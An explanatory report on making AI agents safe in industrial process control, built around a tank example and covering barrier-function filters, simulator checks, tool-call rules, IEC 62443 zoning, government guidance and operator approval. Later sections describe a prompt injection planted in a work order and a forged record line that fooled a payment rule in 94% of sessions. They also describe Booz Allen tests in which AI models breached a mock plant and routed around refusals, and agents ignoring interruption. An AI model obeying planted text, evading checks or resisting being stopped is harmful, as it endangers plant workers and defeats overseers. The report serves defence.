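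*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) tested a safety layer on connected water tanks. A program learned how the tanks behave while the levels were supposed to stay between 45% and 87%. Without the layer, one level briefly fell to 44.8%. With it, all levels stayed within the limits for five rounds of learning over about 2,000 seconds. A difference of one small, brief violation is weak evidence of how often violations would occur in longer use.

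*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports a stronger result on benchmark tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The shield learned its own model of each task and prevented every violation once that model was accurate enough. But the controller was still unsafe without the shield at the end of training, so the later lack of violations did not show that the shield could be removed.

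*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) describes a method meant to reduce this dependence. The method learns from the corrected action instead of the one the controller proposed, and steers the controller towards actions that need no correction.

### A barrier function for the tank

A control barrier function limits how fast a process may approach its limit, and the limit on speed gets tighter as the distance shrinks. On the tank, the distance is the gap g between the highest permitted level and the actual level:

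g = h_max − h.

The filter has to keep g above zero. It does so by never letting the gap shrink faster than a fixed proportion, α, of its current size per minute:

dg/dt ≥ −α·g.

The gap shrinks exactly as fast as the level rises, so dg/dt = −(inflow − outflow)/A, where A is the area of the base. Substituting this and rearranging gives the rule for the agent:

inflow ≤ outflow + A·α·(h_max − h).

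The filter measures the level and the outflow and calculates the right-hand side. If the agent requests a higher inflow than that, the filter reduces it to the permitted value. Otherwise, it passes the command unchanged.

Take A = 2 square metres, α = 0.1 per minute and h_max = 4 metres, the height of the rim. At a level of 3.5 metres, the inflow may exceed the outflow by at most 2 × 0.1 × (4 − 3.5) = 0.1 cubic metres a minute. At 2 metres, the limit is 0.4 cubic metres a minute.

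If the gap starts at g₀ and never shrinks faster than the rule allows, then after t minutes it is at least g₀·e^(−αt), which is always greater than zero, so the liquid never reaches the rim. If the liquid starts at 3.5 metres and the agent keeps raising it as fast as the rule allows, the gap falls from 50 centimetres to 18 after ten minutes and to 2.5 after half an hour.

The proof does not depend on how the agent works, so it holds for a neural network, a language model or an attacker who has taken over the agent, as long as the filter is intact. This is the method's main attraction for AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

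A real design would set h_max below 3.9 metres, the level at which the trip acts. If h_max were at the rim, the agent could raise the level from 3.5 metres to the trip point in 16 minutes without breaking the rule.

### What the proof assumes

The mathematics proves that the rule works if the model is right, the readings are true and the filter acts in time.

Suppose the level sensor reads 0.3 metres low. When the liquid reaches the rim, the sensor reads 3.7 metres, and the filter still allows a surplus of 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06 cubic metres a minute. The tank overflows even though the filter has applied its rule correctly. Starting from a true level of 3.5 metres, an agent that kept adding as much liquid as the filter allowed would fill the tank to the rim in about ten minutes, unless the trip, which has its own sensor, stopped it. To prevent this, engineers can lower h_max by the largest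 sensor error they expect. Allowing for an error of 0.3 metres leaves 0.6 of the tank's 8 cubic metres unused.

Some errors in the model are more serious than others. If the base of the tank is really 1.8 square metres, the gap between the level and the rim shrinks about 11% faster than intended, but still in proportion to its size, so the level never reaches the rim. If the flow meter reads the outflow 0.1 cubic metres a minute too high, the filter lets inflow exceed outflow by that amount even when the tank is full, so the tank overflows.

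The proof also assumes that the filter checks continuously and that the valve responds at once. At 3.5 metres with an outflow of 1 cubic metre a minute, the filter permits an inflow of 1.1. If the pump then stops, the tank fills at the full 1.1 and the liquid reaches the rim in 55 seconds. A filter that runs once a minute could miss this. The filter also has to keep checking the setting already in force, not just new commands, because the tank can overflow without the agent doing anything.

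Language models make timing harder. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) treat the model's response time as a delay in the control loop and a failed call as a lost message that leaves the previous setting in force. They recommend using the language model as a slow supervisor above a fast conventional controller, with a filter on the model's outputs. For the tank, this means the filter should use the readings at the moment it acts, not those the model had when it started generating its answer. Du and Chan consider the widespread lack of formal stability proofs for such systems the field's central open problem.

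Barrier functions are also harder to construct for more complex systems. Kushwaha and Biron's filter had no violations on the pole-and-cart task, but on simulated walking and running tasks, it reduced violations only in some settings.

Even a filter that enforces its safety limits can make the process behave badly. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres et al., 2026) shows that a filter can make a previously stable system cycle endlessly, let some quantities grow without limit, or leave the system stuck in an undesired state. In the tank example, an agent with a target above h_max would keep pushing against the filter and hold the level just below the limit, leaving very little room if the pump fails.

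### Trying commands in a simulator first

A look-ahead filter copies the current state of the plant into a simulator, applies the proposed command and checks what happens over the next simulated half hour or so. If the simulated plant crosses a limit, the filter blocks the command or substitutes a fallback. Engineers often call the simulator a digital twin when it stays synchronized with the real plant.

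Several recent designs use such a simulator to check commands from language-model agents. In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025), a corrective action goes to the plant only after it passes a safety check in simulation. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) adds a loop that prompts the model again when a check fails. *From Detection to Action* (2026) simulates a whole series of actions, including their timing and the plant's interlocks, to catch commands that are harmful only in combination.

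Control theory has a related method, the predictive safety filter, which passes a command only if it can also plan a safe continuation. The filter normally needs a model of the plant. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead learn the filter's parameters by trial and error. They can still formally certify its safety because the filter keeps a fixed mathematical structure. In numerical tests, their filter was safer than conventional model-based filters, intervened less and needed less computing. They have yet to show this on a working plant.

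*OperAItor* compares a simulator with four other checks in 500 runs of its simulated plant. The first, the baseline, checks only that a command has the right format and lies within its permitted range. In the second, another call to the same language model reviews the proposed command. The third is a set of rule gates, which check that the agent cites real plant data, names the hazard, stays within its authority and follows the written procedure, but do not predict how the process will behave. The fourth combines the rule gates with a simulation.

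The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 fault scenarios. Without an agent, there were 18. GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.2 3B are small language models.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, decisions only after new events | Llama 3.2 3B, decisions only after new events | Seconds per decision (repeated decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range only | 9 | 7 | 13 | 21 |
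| Second language-model call | 11 | 6 | 15 | 29 |
| Simulator | 5 | 7 | 12 | 167 |
| Rule gates | 5 | 5 | 7 | 42 |
| Rule gates and simulator | 6 | 7 | 9 | 143 |

When GPT-5 nano could decide every five minutes, the simulator and the rule gates each cut the number of stops from nine to five. When it decided only after new events, the simulator did not help. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops could easily be due to chance. Review by a second language-model call looks like the weakest option, since it made things worse in two of the three series.

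The rule gates' success is surprising because they contain no physics. They may have succeeded partly by improving the agent's proposals, which is useful but different from blocking dangerous commands. In four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama 3.2 3B did nothing under the basic check. With the rule gates, which require a structured record for each action, it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes.

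*OperAItor* does not count wrongly blocked commands, but the reasons it reports for rejections suggest there were many. The rule gates often rejected proposals for paperwork errors, such as a missing step in the procedure. In the series with repeated decisions, the simulator accepted the first proposal only 3% of the time because it required a full recovery from the fault. It could later accept a partial remedy if that was better than doing nothing. In a separate test of 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals, the gates blocked 12.

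The delays would be a serious problem in a real plant. *OperAItor* paused the simulated process while the agent and the filter worked. In the fastest scenario with a single fault, the plant tripped just under seven minutes after a pump failed. GPT-5 nano needed 167 seconds with the simulator, which would have used 40% of that time. Mistral 7B took 405 seconds on the researchers' own hardware, which would have left about ten seconds even if the system had noticed the fault immediately. On the tank, a surplus of 1 cubic metre a minute raises the level by 1.4 metres in 167 seconds.

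The simulator was also an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its hidden state. No real digital twin is that accurate, so these results are probably better than a plant owner could expect.

### When every step passes

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows how a look-ahead filter can pass a series of commands that moves the process away from its intended state. In this single-author preprint, a language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. The filter simulated each target's effects 30 minutes ahead and checked them against nine limits. If it blocked a target, it substituted the last one it had accepted.

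At some operating points, the model treated the plant's disturbed state as its new target. As the purity drifted, the model moved the target along with it in small steps. The filter passed each early target because the 30-minute simulation for that target stayed within all nine limits. The danger came from the targets the model would choose later, which the filter did not simulate.

The filter eventually intervened and kept the drift within bounds. At the worst operating point, it cut the largest accumulated deviations from the correct purity by more than 90%. But it could not return the process to that purity, because its fallback target had also drifted by then. None of the runs that Rosenthal examined recovered within the hour. Adding a line to the prompt that told the model to hold the original specification reduced drifting runs from six in ten to none. Correcting the agent's instructions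 was the better remedy here, with the filter as a backstop.

Rosenthal also reports that the filter blocked 590 of 1,839 proposed commands, or 32%. Of these blocks, 534 occurred because the normal purity target lay exactly on one of the limits. The ordinary controls overshot the target by a tiny amount, and the filter counted this as a violation.

In 221 cases, the filter blocked the correct target and replaced it with the same target. In another 318, it replaced a worse target with the correct one. The remaining 51 blocks came at the first command, when there was no earlier target to fall back on, and ended the run. At one operating point, this happened in all 50 runs. Most of these problems would probably disappear if the operating target were slightly inside the limit. The tank's owner could make the same mistake by giving the agent a target level equal to h_max.

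The filter detected 100% of the unsafe proposals, but Rosenthal warns against treating this as a success. The filter's own simulation determined which proposals counted as unsafe, so the figure shows only that the log was consistent. An independent test would need a different model of the column or the column itself.

### Rules around a language model's tool calls

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a function, such as setting the inflow or stopping the pump. A tool-call filter checks the function's name, its inputs and, in some designs, the history of the session. It then allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person.

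Published results look good but come from outside industrial plants. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentSpec, a rule language that prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents. Another system, Agent-C, followed its rules about the order of actions perfectly in tests based on retail and airline tasks. Neither result shows whether the rules themselves would be sufficient for a plant.

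Kekatos and colleagues measured how often general rules raise false alarms. They replayed recorded sessions of agents that handled banking, email and travel, including some sessions that an attacker had manipulated. Five rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, flagged 70% of the successful attacks. The rules also flagged 29% of the 123 harmless sessions, which is too many for automatic blocking. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action, legitimate or not.

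A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52% of the successful attacks and only at that call in another 18%. No rule fired in the remaining 30%. The team worked from recordings, so the figures don't show how an agent would behave after a refusal.

More specific rules gave fewer false alarms. One rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. It reduced false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79% to 70%. An attacker could defeat the rule by planting one line of text that looked like an account record, which worked in 94% of the sessions the rule would otherwise have flagged. The team blocked this attack by trusting a record only if it answered a query the agent had made, but an attacker who controls the database can still defeat the rule.

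The same weakness could affect the tank. Suppose a rule lets the agent raise the inflow only if the log shows that the pump is running. A maintenance note that imitates a log entry could satisfy the rule while the pump is off. The filter should read the pump's status directly from the equipment.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks is enough for such agents. A plan can be checked against instructions and policy before anyone looks at the plant. Checking whether current conditions are the ones the system was designed for requires sensor readings, and whether the process stays safe as it changes becomes clear only during operation. Their argument is mainly about the checks, and they accept that one component could contain all three stages. For the tank, a tool-call rule could stop an unauthorised change and a barrier function could limit the inflow, but neither could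 replace the other.

An owner can't multiply these layers' failure probabilities as in a LOPA calculation, because layers that check for different problems don't catch each other's misses. If each of three layers misses its own kind of problem one time in 100, the chance that at least one problem gets through can be as high as three in 100.

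## Which security checks limit what an agent can reach, and do they hold?

A run-time filter protects the tank only if every command passes through it. An agent that can also write directly to the PLC, or change the filter's limits, can overfill the tank without breaking any of the filter's rules. Security checks close off these routes and make it harder for an outsider to reach the equipment through the agent.

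### Zones, conduits and security levels

The main international standard for the security of industrial control systems is IEC 62443, a series of documents for plant owners, integrators and equipment makers. An owner who follows it divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and lists every permitted connection between them, known as conduits. Firewalls or similar devices block all other traffic between zones.

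The tank could have four zones. The business zone contains the office network and maintenance records, and the agent has a zone to itself. The control zone contains the PLC, the ordinary level sensor, the inlet valve and the run-time filter. The safety zone contains the trip. One conduit carries readings to the agent, and another carries its requested inflow back to the filter. No conduit lets the agent send anything to the safety zone.

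Each zone has a security level, which describes the kind of attacker it should withstand:

| Security level | Protects against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources and skills specific to industrial control |
| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and strong motivation |

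These levels are easy to confuse with SILs, but they have no failure probability attached, so an owner can't use them in a LOPA calculation.

The standard distinguishes three security levels. The target level is what the owner needs, based on a risk assessment. The capable level is what a product can provide when technicians configure it correctly, and certificates usually cover this level. The achieved level is what the installed zone actually provides. Suppose the tank's owner sets a target of 2 for the control zone and buys a PLC capable of level 3. If technicians leave the default password in place, the zone may not achieve even level 1.

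A zone can also have different security levels for different kinds of protection. A competitor learning how full the tank is would do little harm, but a forged reading could cause an overflow, so the owner would set a higher target for the reading's integrity than for its secrecy.

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that owners who follow IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI" because firewalls will block any AI feature that tries to communicate outside its zone without permission. This works for a feature that contacts its maker over the internet, but it is less convincing for an agent that has permission to control equipment, because the same conduit carries its good and bad commands. A firewall that lets the agent set a tank's inflow will pass a request for 1.5 cubic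 metres a minute whether the tank is empty or nearly full.

### A narrow route for the agent

The agent should have its own identity. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to log an AI system's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. If the agent uses an operator's account, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent or the operator stopped a pump. Some filters also need to tell the two apart. In Joo and Kim's tests, for example, the checks refused commands that came too soon after a person had touched the controls.

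The plant account should also be separate from any office account. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other American agencies and departments, advises against directly connecting business and plant login systems. If an agent on the business network used the same account in the plant, anyone who stole its password could also command the valve.

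Least privilege means that an account has only the rights its job requires. CISA suggests setting these rights for individual data tags, which are named values in a PLC. The tank's agent needs very few:

| Item | Agent can read | Agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| Level, outflow and pump status | Yes | No |
| Requested inflow | Yes | Yes, through the filter |
| The filter's limits | Yes | No |
| Trip status | Yes, as a copy | No |
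| Trip limit and bypass | No | No |
| PLC program | No | No |

An attacker who took over this account could request a bad inflow but could not switch off the protections against it.

Many older controllers can't enforce such a table because they don't check who is sending a command. A gateway in front of the controller can enforce it instead. But the gateway needs broad rights of its own, so an attacker who takes it over gains access to everything behind it.

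CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to a buffer and the AI system reads it there, with no standing connection into the plant. A data diode enforces this one-way flow in hardware. It protects the plant well when an assistant only forecasts alarms, because nothing that happens to the assistant can move a valve through that link.

An agent that sets the inflow has to send requests into the control zone. The owner can still avoid a standing inbound connection if the agent leaves each request in the buffer and a program inside the zone collects it every ten seconds. The program accepts a single number between 0 and 1.5 and passes it to the filter. No outside system can then open a connection to the PLC, although a wrong number can still get through. The filter must be in the control zone, where it can read the sensors without the ten-second delay, because a surplus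 of 1 cubic metre a minute raises the level by about 8 centimetres in that time.

Keeping the agent separate from the safety instrumented system (SIS) is probably the most important check. Attackers have targeted safety systems before, using the Trisis malware. In the layer of protection analysis (LOPA) example, weekly demands on the trip led to only about 0.02 overflows a year. But if an attacker took over an agent whose account could bypass the trip, the first attempt could cause an overflow.

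We have little direct evidence of how much these access controls reduce accidents. An IBM study cited in Food Engineering found that 97% of organizations whose AI models or applications were breached lacked proper access controls for them. We can't tell how much the controls help without the same figure for organizations that had no breach. The breaches were also in business systems rather than plants.

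### Instructions hidden in plant data

A conventional level controller reads only numbers, so text in a maintenance record has no effect on it. A language model, however, receives the owner's instructions, the latest readings, alarm messages and work orders together as text. Developers train models to give priority to the owner's instructions, but this doesn't always work, so prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text such as a work order, remains possible.

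An injected instruction could be hidden in many places in a plant's data. Engineers name each tag and often add a description, integrators write the alarm messages, and contractors fill in work orders from the business network. Many of these people aren't authorized to operate a valve. If a language-model agent reads what they write and acts on it, they may be able to operate one through the agent.

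Suppose a work order for the tank falsely states that the level sensor reads one metre too high and that the agent should raise the inflow to compensate. The agent obeys, and the tank overflows. The firewall and login system don't block this because the agent is using its own account and a permitted conduit. An old work order, written before a technician replaced the sensor, could cause the same overflow without any malicious intent.

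Some defences depend on the model resisting malicious instructions in the text it reads. An owner can tell the model to ignore instructions in data, choose a model trained to do so, or have a second model review the first one's decisions. These measures may stop many attempts, but an attacker can keep trying new wording, and the second model may read the same misleading work order as the first.

Other checks work even if the hidden text completely deceives the model. The simplest is to give the agent that controls the inflow no free text, only numbers and fixed codes such as "pump running" or "pump stopped". A separate assistant can read work orders if it has no permission to change anything. The owner must also keep that assistant's summaries away from the control agent, because they could contain a hidden instruction.

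Permissions and physical limits also hold whether or not the model has been misled. The barrier function from the previous section limits the inflow as the tank fills, whatever instructions the work order contains, and the trip is the last defence. But none of these checks prevents a bad choice within the permitted range, so an attacker could still make the agent keep the tank almost empty and starve the next process.

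False readings are harder to contain because they can lead both the filter and the agent to wrong decisions. One remedy is to compare the readings with each other. In a tank with a base of 2 square metres, if inflow exceeds outflow by 0.2 cubic metres a minute, the level should rise by 10 centimetres a minute. If the flow meters have shown that surplus for ten minutes but the level reading hasn't changed, at least one instrument is wrong, and the liquid may be a metre higher than the reading shows.

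An attacker who changes all three readings consistently can defeat this comparison. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. For the tank, staff could use a copy of the trip's separate level reading or look at a sight glass. The agencies also warn of data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from. A controller trained on false level records could repeat the error in operation, and the filter and the trip would then have to catch it.

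### What the government guidance covers

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is voluntary guidance with four principles. CISA and ASD's ACSC issued it with partners including the US National Security Agency, which announced it on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025).

The first principle in the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is to understand AI, including its risks and how responsibility is divided between the owner, the AI maker and the equipment supplier. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions because a model can produce a plausible but false answer, and an operator who relies on it may create unsafe conditions. They are also concerned that staff will lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

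The second principle is to consider whether and how to use AI in a particular plant. Owners should first check whether established technology would do the job. If they buy an AI product, they should ask the supplier to disclose its AI features, warn them of signs that the AI can give improper advice, and let them switch those features off. They should also ask whether the product can run on site without constant internet access. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control when no person is in the loop.

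Under the third principle, governance and assurance, owners should assign responsibilities, carry out audits, test the system away from live equipment first, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI. The agencies admit that international AI standards are broadly aimed at IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. The three documents they list, all from the European standards body ETSI, cover the security of AI models and their data supply, so a product could meet all three and still control plant equipment poorly.

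The fourth principle covers oversight and failsafes. People remain responsible for functional safety. Owners should list every AI component, record its inputs and outputs, and plan for its failures, including how to bypass or replace it.

The agencies give no values for the fallback thresholds. No single value would suit every plant, but the owner is left with a difficult choice. On the tank, the PLC could go back to holding the level at 2 metres if it receives no valid request for 30 seconds or if the level passes 3.5 metres. With a surplus of 1 cubic metre a minute, the level would rise by a quarter of a metre in those 30 seconds. The PLC has to apply the thresholds itself, because a faulty agent may not detect its own fault.

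The guidance is more useful for AI that gives advice than for agents that act. Both of its worked examples are about predictive maintenance, in which a model forecasts when equipment will need attention. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They mention prompt injection only in passing.

The US agency CISA and its partners published a guide on 29 April 2026 to applying zero trust to OT. Under this approach, owners don't trust a user or device just because it is inside the network. They assume that an intruder may already be there and check each request for access. CISA and its partners consider it neither reasonable nor feasible to copy office IT methods wholesale, because old equipment may lack security features and even a routine network scan can knock it offline.

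The guide also calls for emergency accounts so that strict access controls never lock staff out in a crisis. Only people should be able to use such an account on the tank, because an agent with access could bypass every limit in the table above.

CISA also warns that segmentation, the division of a network into separate parts, is not foolproof. People can bridge an isolated network, configure it badly or write rules that let too much through. Each zone should be able to work without outside networks, so the tank's ordinary level control must continue if the link to the agent fails.

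On 8 October 2026 the NSA released its own zero-trust guidance for OT, mainly for defence and national security systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the announcement set no deadline. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency warns that AI in OT creates new openings for attackers and that attackers use AI to find targets and develop attacks faster. The American standards institute NIST is also adding zero-trust advice to its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), in a draft revision open for comment until 30 November 2026.

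### Booz Allen's attack tests

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy, tested whether such checks hold by attacking them with AI models in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes the target as a mock manufacturing plant, with hundreds of office and industrial devices arranged in zones like those of a working factory. The equipment included real controllers, the software that operators use to supervise a plant, a motor drive and a robotic arm.

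Booz Allen published its results on 6 October 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The company used two advanced models, which it did not name. The operators gave the models the network's boundaries and general directions, but no source code, technical documents or advanced guidance on operational technology (OT).

The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models needed human approval before exploiting any weakness or doing anything with a physical effect, so the tests did not demonstrate a fully autonomous attack. The approval step was a safety rule for the experiment. It did not test whether plant staff would have stopped the attack, because the people giving approval were the ones running it.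 Neither article makes clear whether the 16 minutes include time spent waiting for approval.

Several defences had some effect:

| Defence | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Firewalls and network segmentation | Delayed or blocked some actions |
| Security software on individual computers | Delayed or blocked some actions, or flagged unusual activity |
| A controller's own refusal | Rejected a stop command at first |
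| A local-control setting | Prevented a remote motor start in one run |

After a refusal, the models often changed their method or found another route. The most interesting result for the tank is the local-control setting, which makes a machine ignore remote commands no matter how clever the sender is. However, it blocked one start in one run, which is very little evidence. Many PLCs have a similar protection, a key switch that a person must turn before anyone can change the program.

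A shared gateway was a serious weakness because it already had authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the models had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway had a route to all of them. If the tank's agent worked through such a gateway, the gateway would have to enforce the agent's narrow rights, and the gateway should not be able to command the trip.

One model also wrote that it could send commands to the equipment and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model inferred this capability, and that the test did not show that false measurements had deceived a real operator. The possibility is still another reason for a separate alarm display on the tank.

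The models were harder to detect when they used the plant's normal protocols and trusted connections. An agent that helps run a plant uses these all the time, so monitoring for unusual traffic may miss an agent that has gone wrong. Monitoring changes to controllers and industrial functions, as Booz Allen recommends, would be more useful here. Booz Allen also recommends stricter segmentation, less remote access, removing default passwords, and keeping backups of controller programs that staff have practised restoring.

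Booz Allen's eight successes out of eight can't show how often attacks on real plants would succeed, because the company chose both the objectives and the test plant. Even if the eight objectives had been a random sample, the true success rate could be as low as 69%, at 95% confidence. The company calls the findings preliminary, and Eurasia Review notes that independent replication is still needed. Others can't repeat the tests exactly without knowing which models the company used.

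The tests are even less informative about individual defences, because neither Help Net Security nor InfoCom reports how many attempts each one faced and stopped, which an owner would need to know to compare them. Neither lists a SIS among the equipment, so the results don't show whether an attacker could have reached a trip placed in its own zone. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, because it sells a product meant to mislead AI attackers. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* describes the product and company tests in which coordinated countermeasures cut such attackers' success by more than 95%.

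A study by the security company Frenos tested how well AI models could plan attacks on infrastructure. The three best of ten models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, using information that the researchers supplied, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. A real access check would stop a plan that assumed such access, so the success rate for plans probably overstates the success rate for attacks.

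In May 2026 the security company Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI against several Mexican government organizations. The AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible route to the control systems, but Help Net Security reports no evidence that the intruder reached them. The boundary around the control systems may have held, but the account doesn't identify which check, if any, stopped the intruder.

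More independent tests may follow. In July 2026 CESER (2026), the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, announced Stormbreaker, a test environment for evaluating language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology.

If Booz Allen's results hold up, they weaken the assumption that separates security level 2, meant to stop attackers with general skills, from level 3, meant to stop those who understand industrial control. In the tests, the models supplied much of that specialist knowledge. An owner who chose a target of level 2 because few criminals know how a PLC works would then have reason to reconsider it.

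Many plants lack more basic protection. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Much of the affected equipment was exposed to the internet, had a default password or none, and was not segmented from other networks. If an owner added an AI agent to such a plant without fixing these faults, an intruder could bypass all of the agent's access limits by going straight to the controllers.

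## Can an operator's approval count as a safety barrier?

Owners who don't trust an agent on its own can put an operator between it and the equipment, and the government guidance favours keeping a person in the loop. In a risk calculation, the operator counts as a barrier only if there is evidence that he or she stops bad commands in time. How likely the operator is to do so depends on the job the owner assigns.

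### Approving, supervising and responding to alarms

An operator can approve each command, supervise the agent and step in when something looks wrong, or respond to an alarm. On the tank, an approving operator accepts or refuses every change to the inflow before it takes effect. A supervising operator watches the level while the agent changes the inflow by itself. An operator who responds to alarms can do other work until the level reaches, say, 3.5 metres. All three jobs have the same five requirements:

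| Requirement | Approving commands | Supervising | Responding to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Spots the bad request among routine ones | Spots trouble without a prompt | Hears the alarm and picks it out from others |
| Time | The command waits until the check is finished | Trouble develops slowly enough to stop | The valve can close before the tank overflows |
| Independent information | A level reading that bypasses the agent | A level reading that bypasses the agent | An alarm with its own sensor and display |
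| Competence | Can judge whether an inflow is safe | Can run the tank by hand | Knows the response and has practised it |
| Authority | Can refuse without penalty for lost production | Can switch the agent off | Can stop the flow without asking a manager |

Supervision is the hardest operator role to count as a safety barrier because the operator gets no signal to act. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) describes how people who supervise a machine that rarely fails become worse at predicting what it will do. When it does fail, they may struggle to find the cause and choose a response.

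Stopping the agent can also go wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that an agent may return control only after the damage is done, or carry on after the user tries to interrupt it. The tank's stop switch should therefore make the PLC ignore the agent's requests, rather than tell the agent to stop.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop helps only if that person can see what is happening without relying on the agent. After a false report like those in Joo and Kim's tests, an operator who sees only the agent's account has no reason to refuse its next request.

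### The usual credit for an alarm

Analysts commonly give an operator's response to an alarm a PFD of 0.1, as in the tank's risk calculation. But *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) notes that some companies gave alarms no credit, while others allowed a risk reduction factor of up to 100.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, alarm, operator and valve as a single safety function. If an owner claims that this function reduces risk by a factor of more than 10, HSE classes all of it, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system.

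In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) accept even a PFD of 0.1 on expert judgement alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, follows explicit instructions, can respond alone and can see whether the action is working. Otherwise, the analyst needs a more detailed calculation or results from drills.

Suppose the tank's alarm sounds at 3.5 metres while the inflow exceeds the outflow by 0.1 cubic metres a minute. The level rises 5 centimetres a minute, so the operator has 10 minutes before the tank overflows and 8 minutes before the trip acts. The PFD of 0.1 therefore can't be assumed.

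The analyst next compares the time available with the time needed. Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes for the decision in a simple process and ten in a complex one, provided the operator has a troubleshooting guide. If the operator also needs a minute to notice the alarm and another to close the valve from the control room, the total is seven minutes for a simple fault and twelve for a complex one, so only the simple response fits within the ten minutes before the accident. Bridges and colleagues also prefer the response to take no more than half of the available time, or five minutes here, and even the simple response would be too slow by that standard.

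Moving the alarm down to 3 metres would double the time to 20 minutes. But if the agent normally keeps the tank above 3 metres, the alarm would sound constantly. With a larger surplus of 1 cubic metre a minute, the tank would overflow two minutes after an alarm at 3 metres, so the operator's response would deserve no credit.

Drills can provide direct evidence of how reliably operators respond to alarms. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies, covering 12 alarm responses. In the tests they describe, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing the alarm and timed the response. Every operator succeeded in time. If the drills are treated as one sample, this result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%, at 95% confidence. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the rate to allow for the stress of a real event, which would still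 keep the upper limit below 10%. But because operators were handed a description of the alarm, the drills did not test whether they would notice it.

The same operator can't count twice in one scenario, so if one person both approves commands and responds to alarms, the tank's owner shouldn't claim credit for both. Someone who has just approved a bad command may still believe it was right when the alarm sounds.

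### What happens when the agent does the practice

An agent that handles most upsets leaves operators with fewer chances to practise. To estimate the effect, Bridges and colleagues start from a lowest error rate of 0.0008 and multiply it by factors for stress, fatigue, training and other conditions. The factor for practice is

(250/n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n/1000)²,

where n is the number of times a year that an operator performs or rehearses the response. For one practice a year, the factor is about 27. With a doubling for stress and a factor of 1 for every other condition, the PFD is 0.04. For one practice every five years, the factor is 72 and the PFD is 0.12, which is too high for any credit.

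Both values are optimistic because, according to Bridges and colleagues, a site very rarely has a factor of 1 for every condition. The slight fatigue they consider normal in process plants would raise the PFD for yearly practice to 0.09, and written procedures of the usual quality would raise it far above 0.1.

This is a consultancy's own formula, so the exact values are uncertain, but it suggests that an owner who installs an agent should add drills. Self-reports of lost skill are weaker evidence. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users before the main experiment, and one said that generating everything with AI was making their coding skills "rusty".

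### AI advice in a simulated control room

Good AI advice can help operators, at least with simple faults. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group worked without special aids. The other groups had prioritised alarms alone, prioritised alarms with on-screen procedures, or both aids plus an AI system that detected faults early and recommended what to do.

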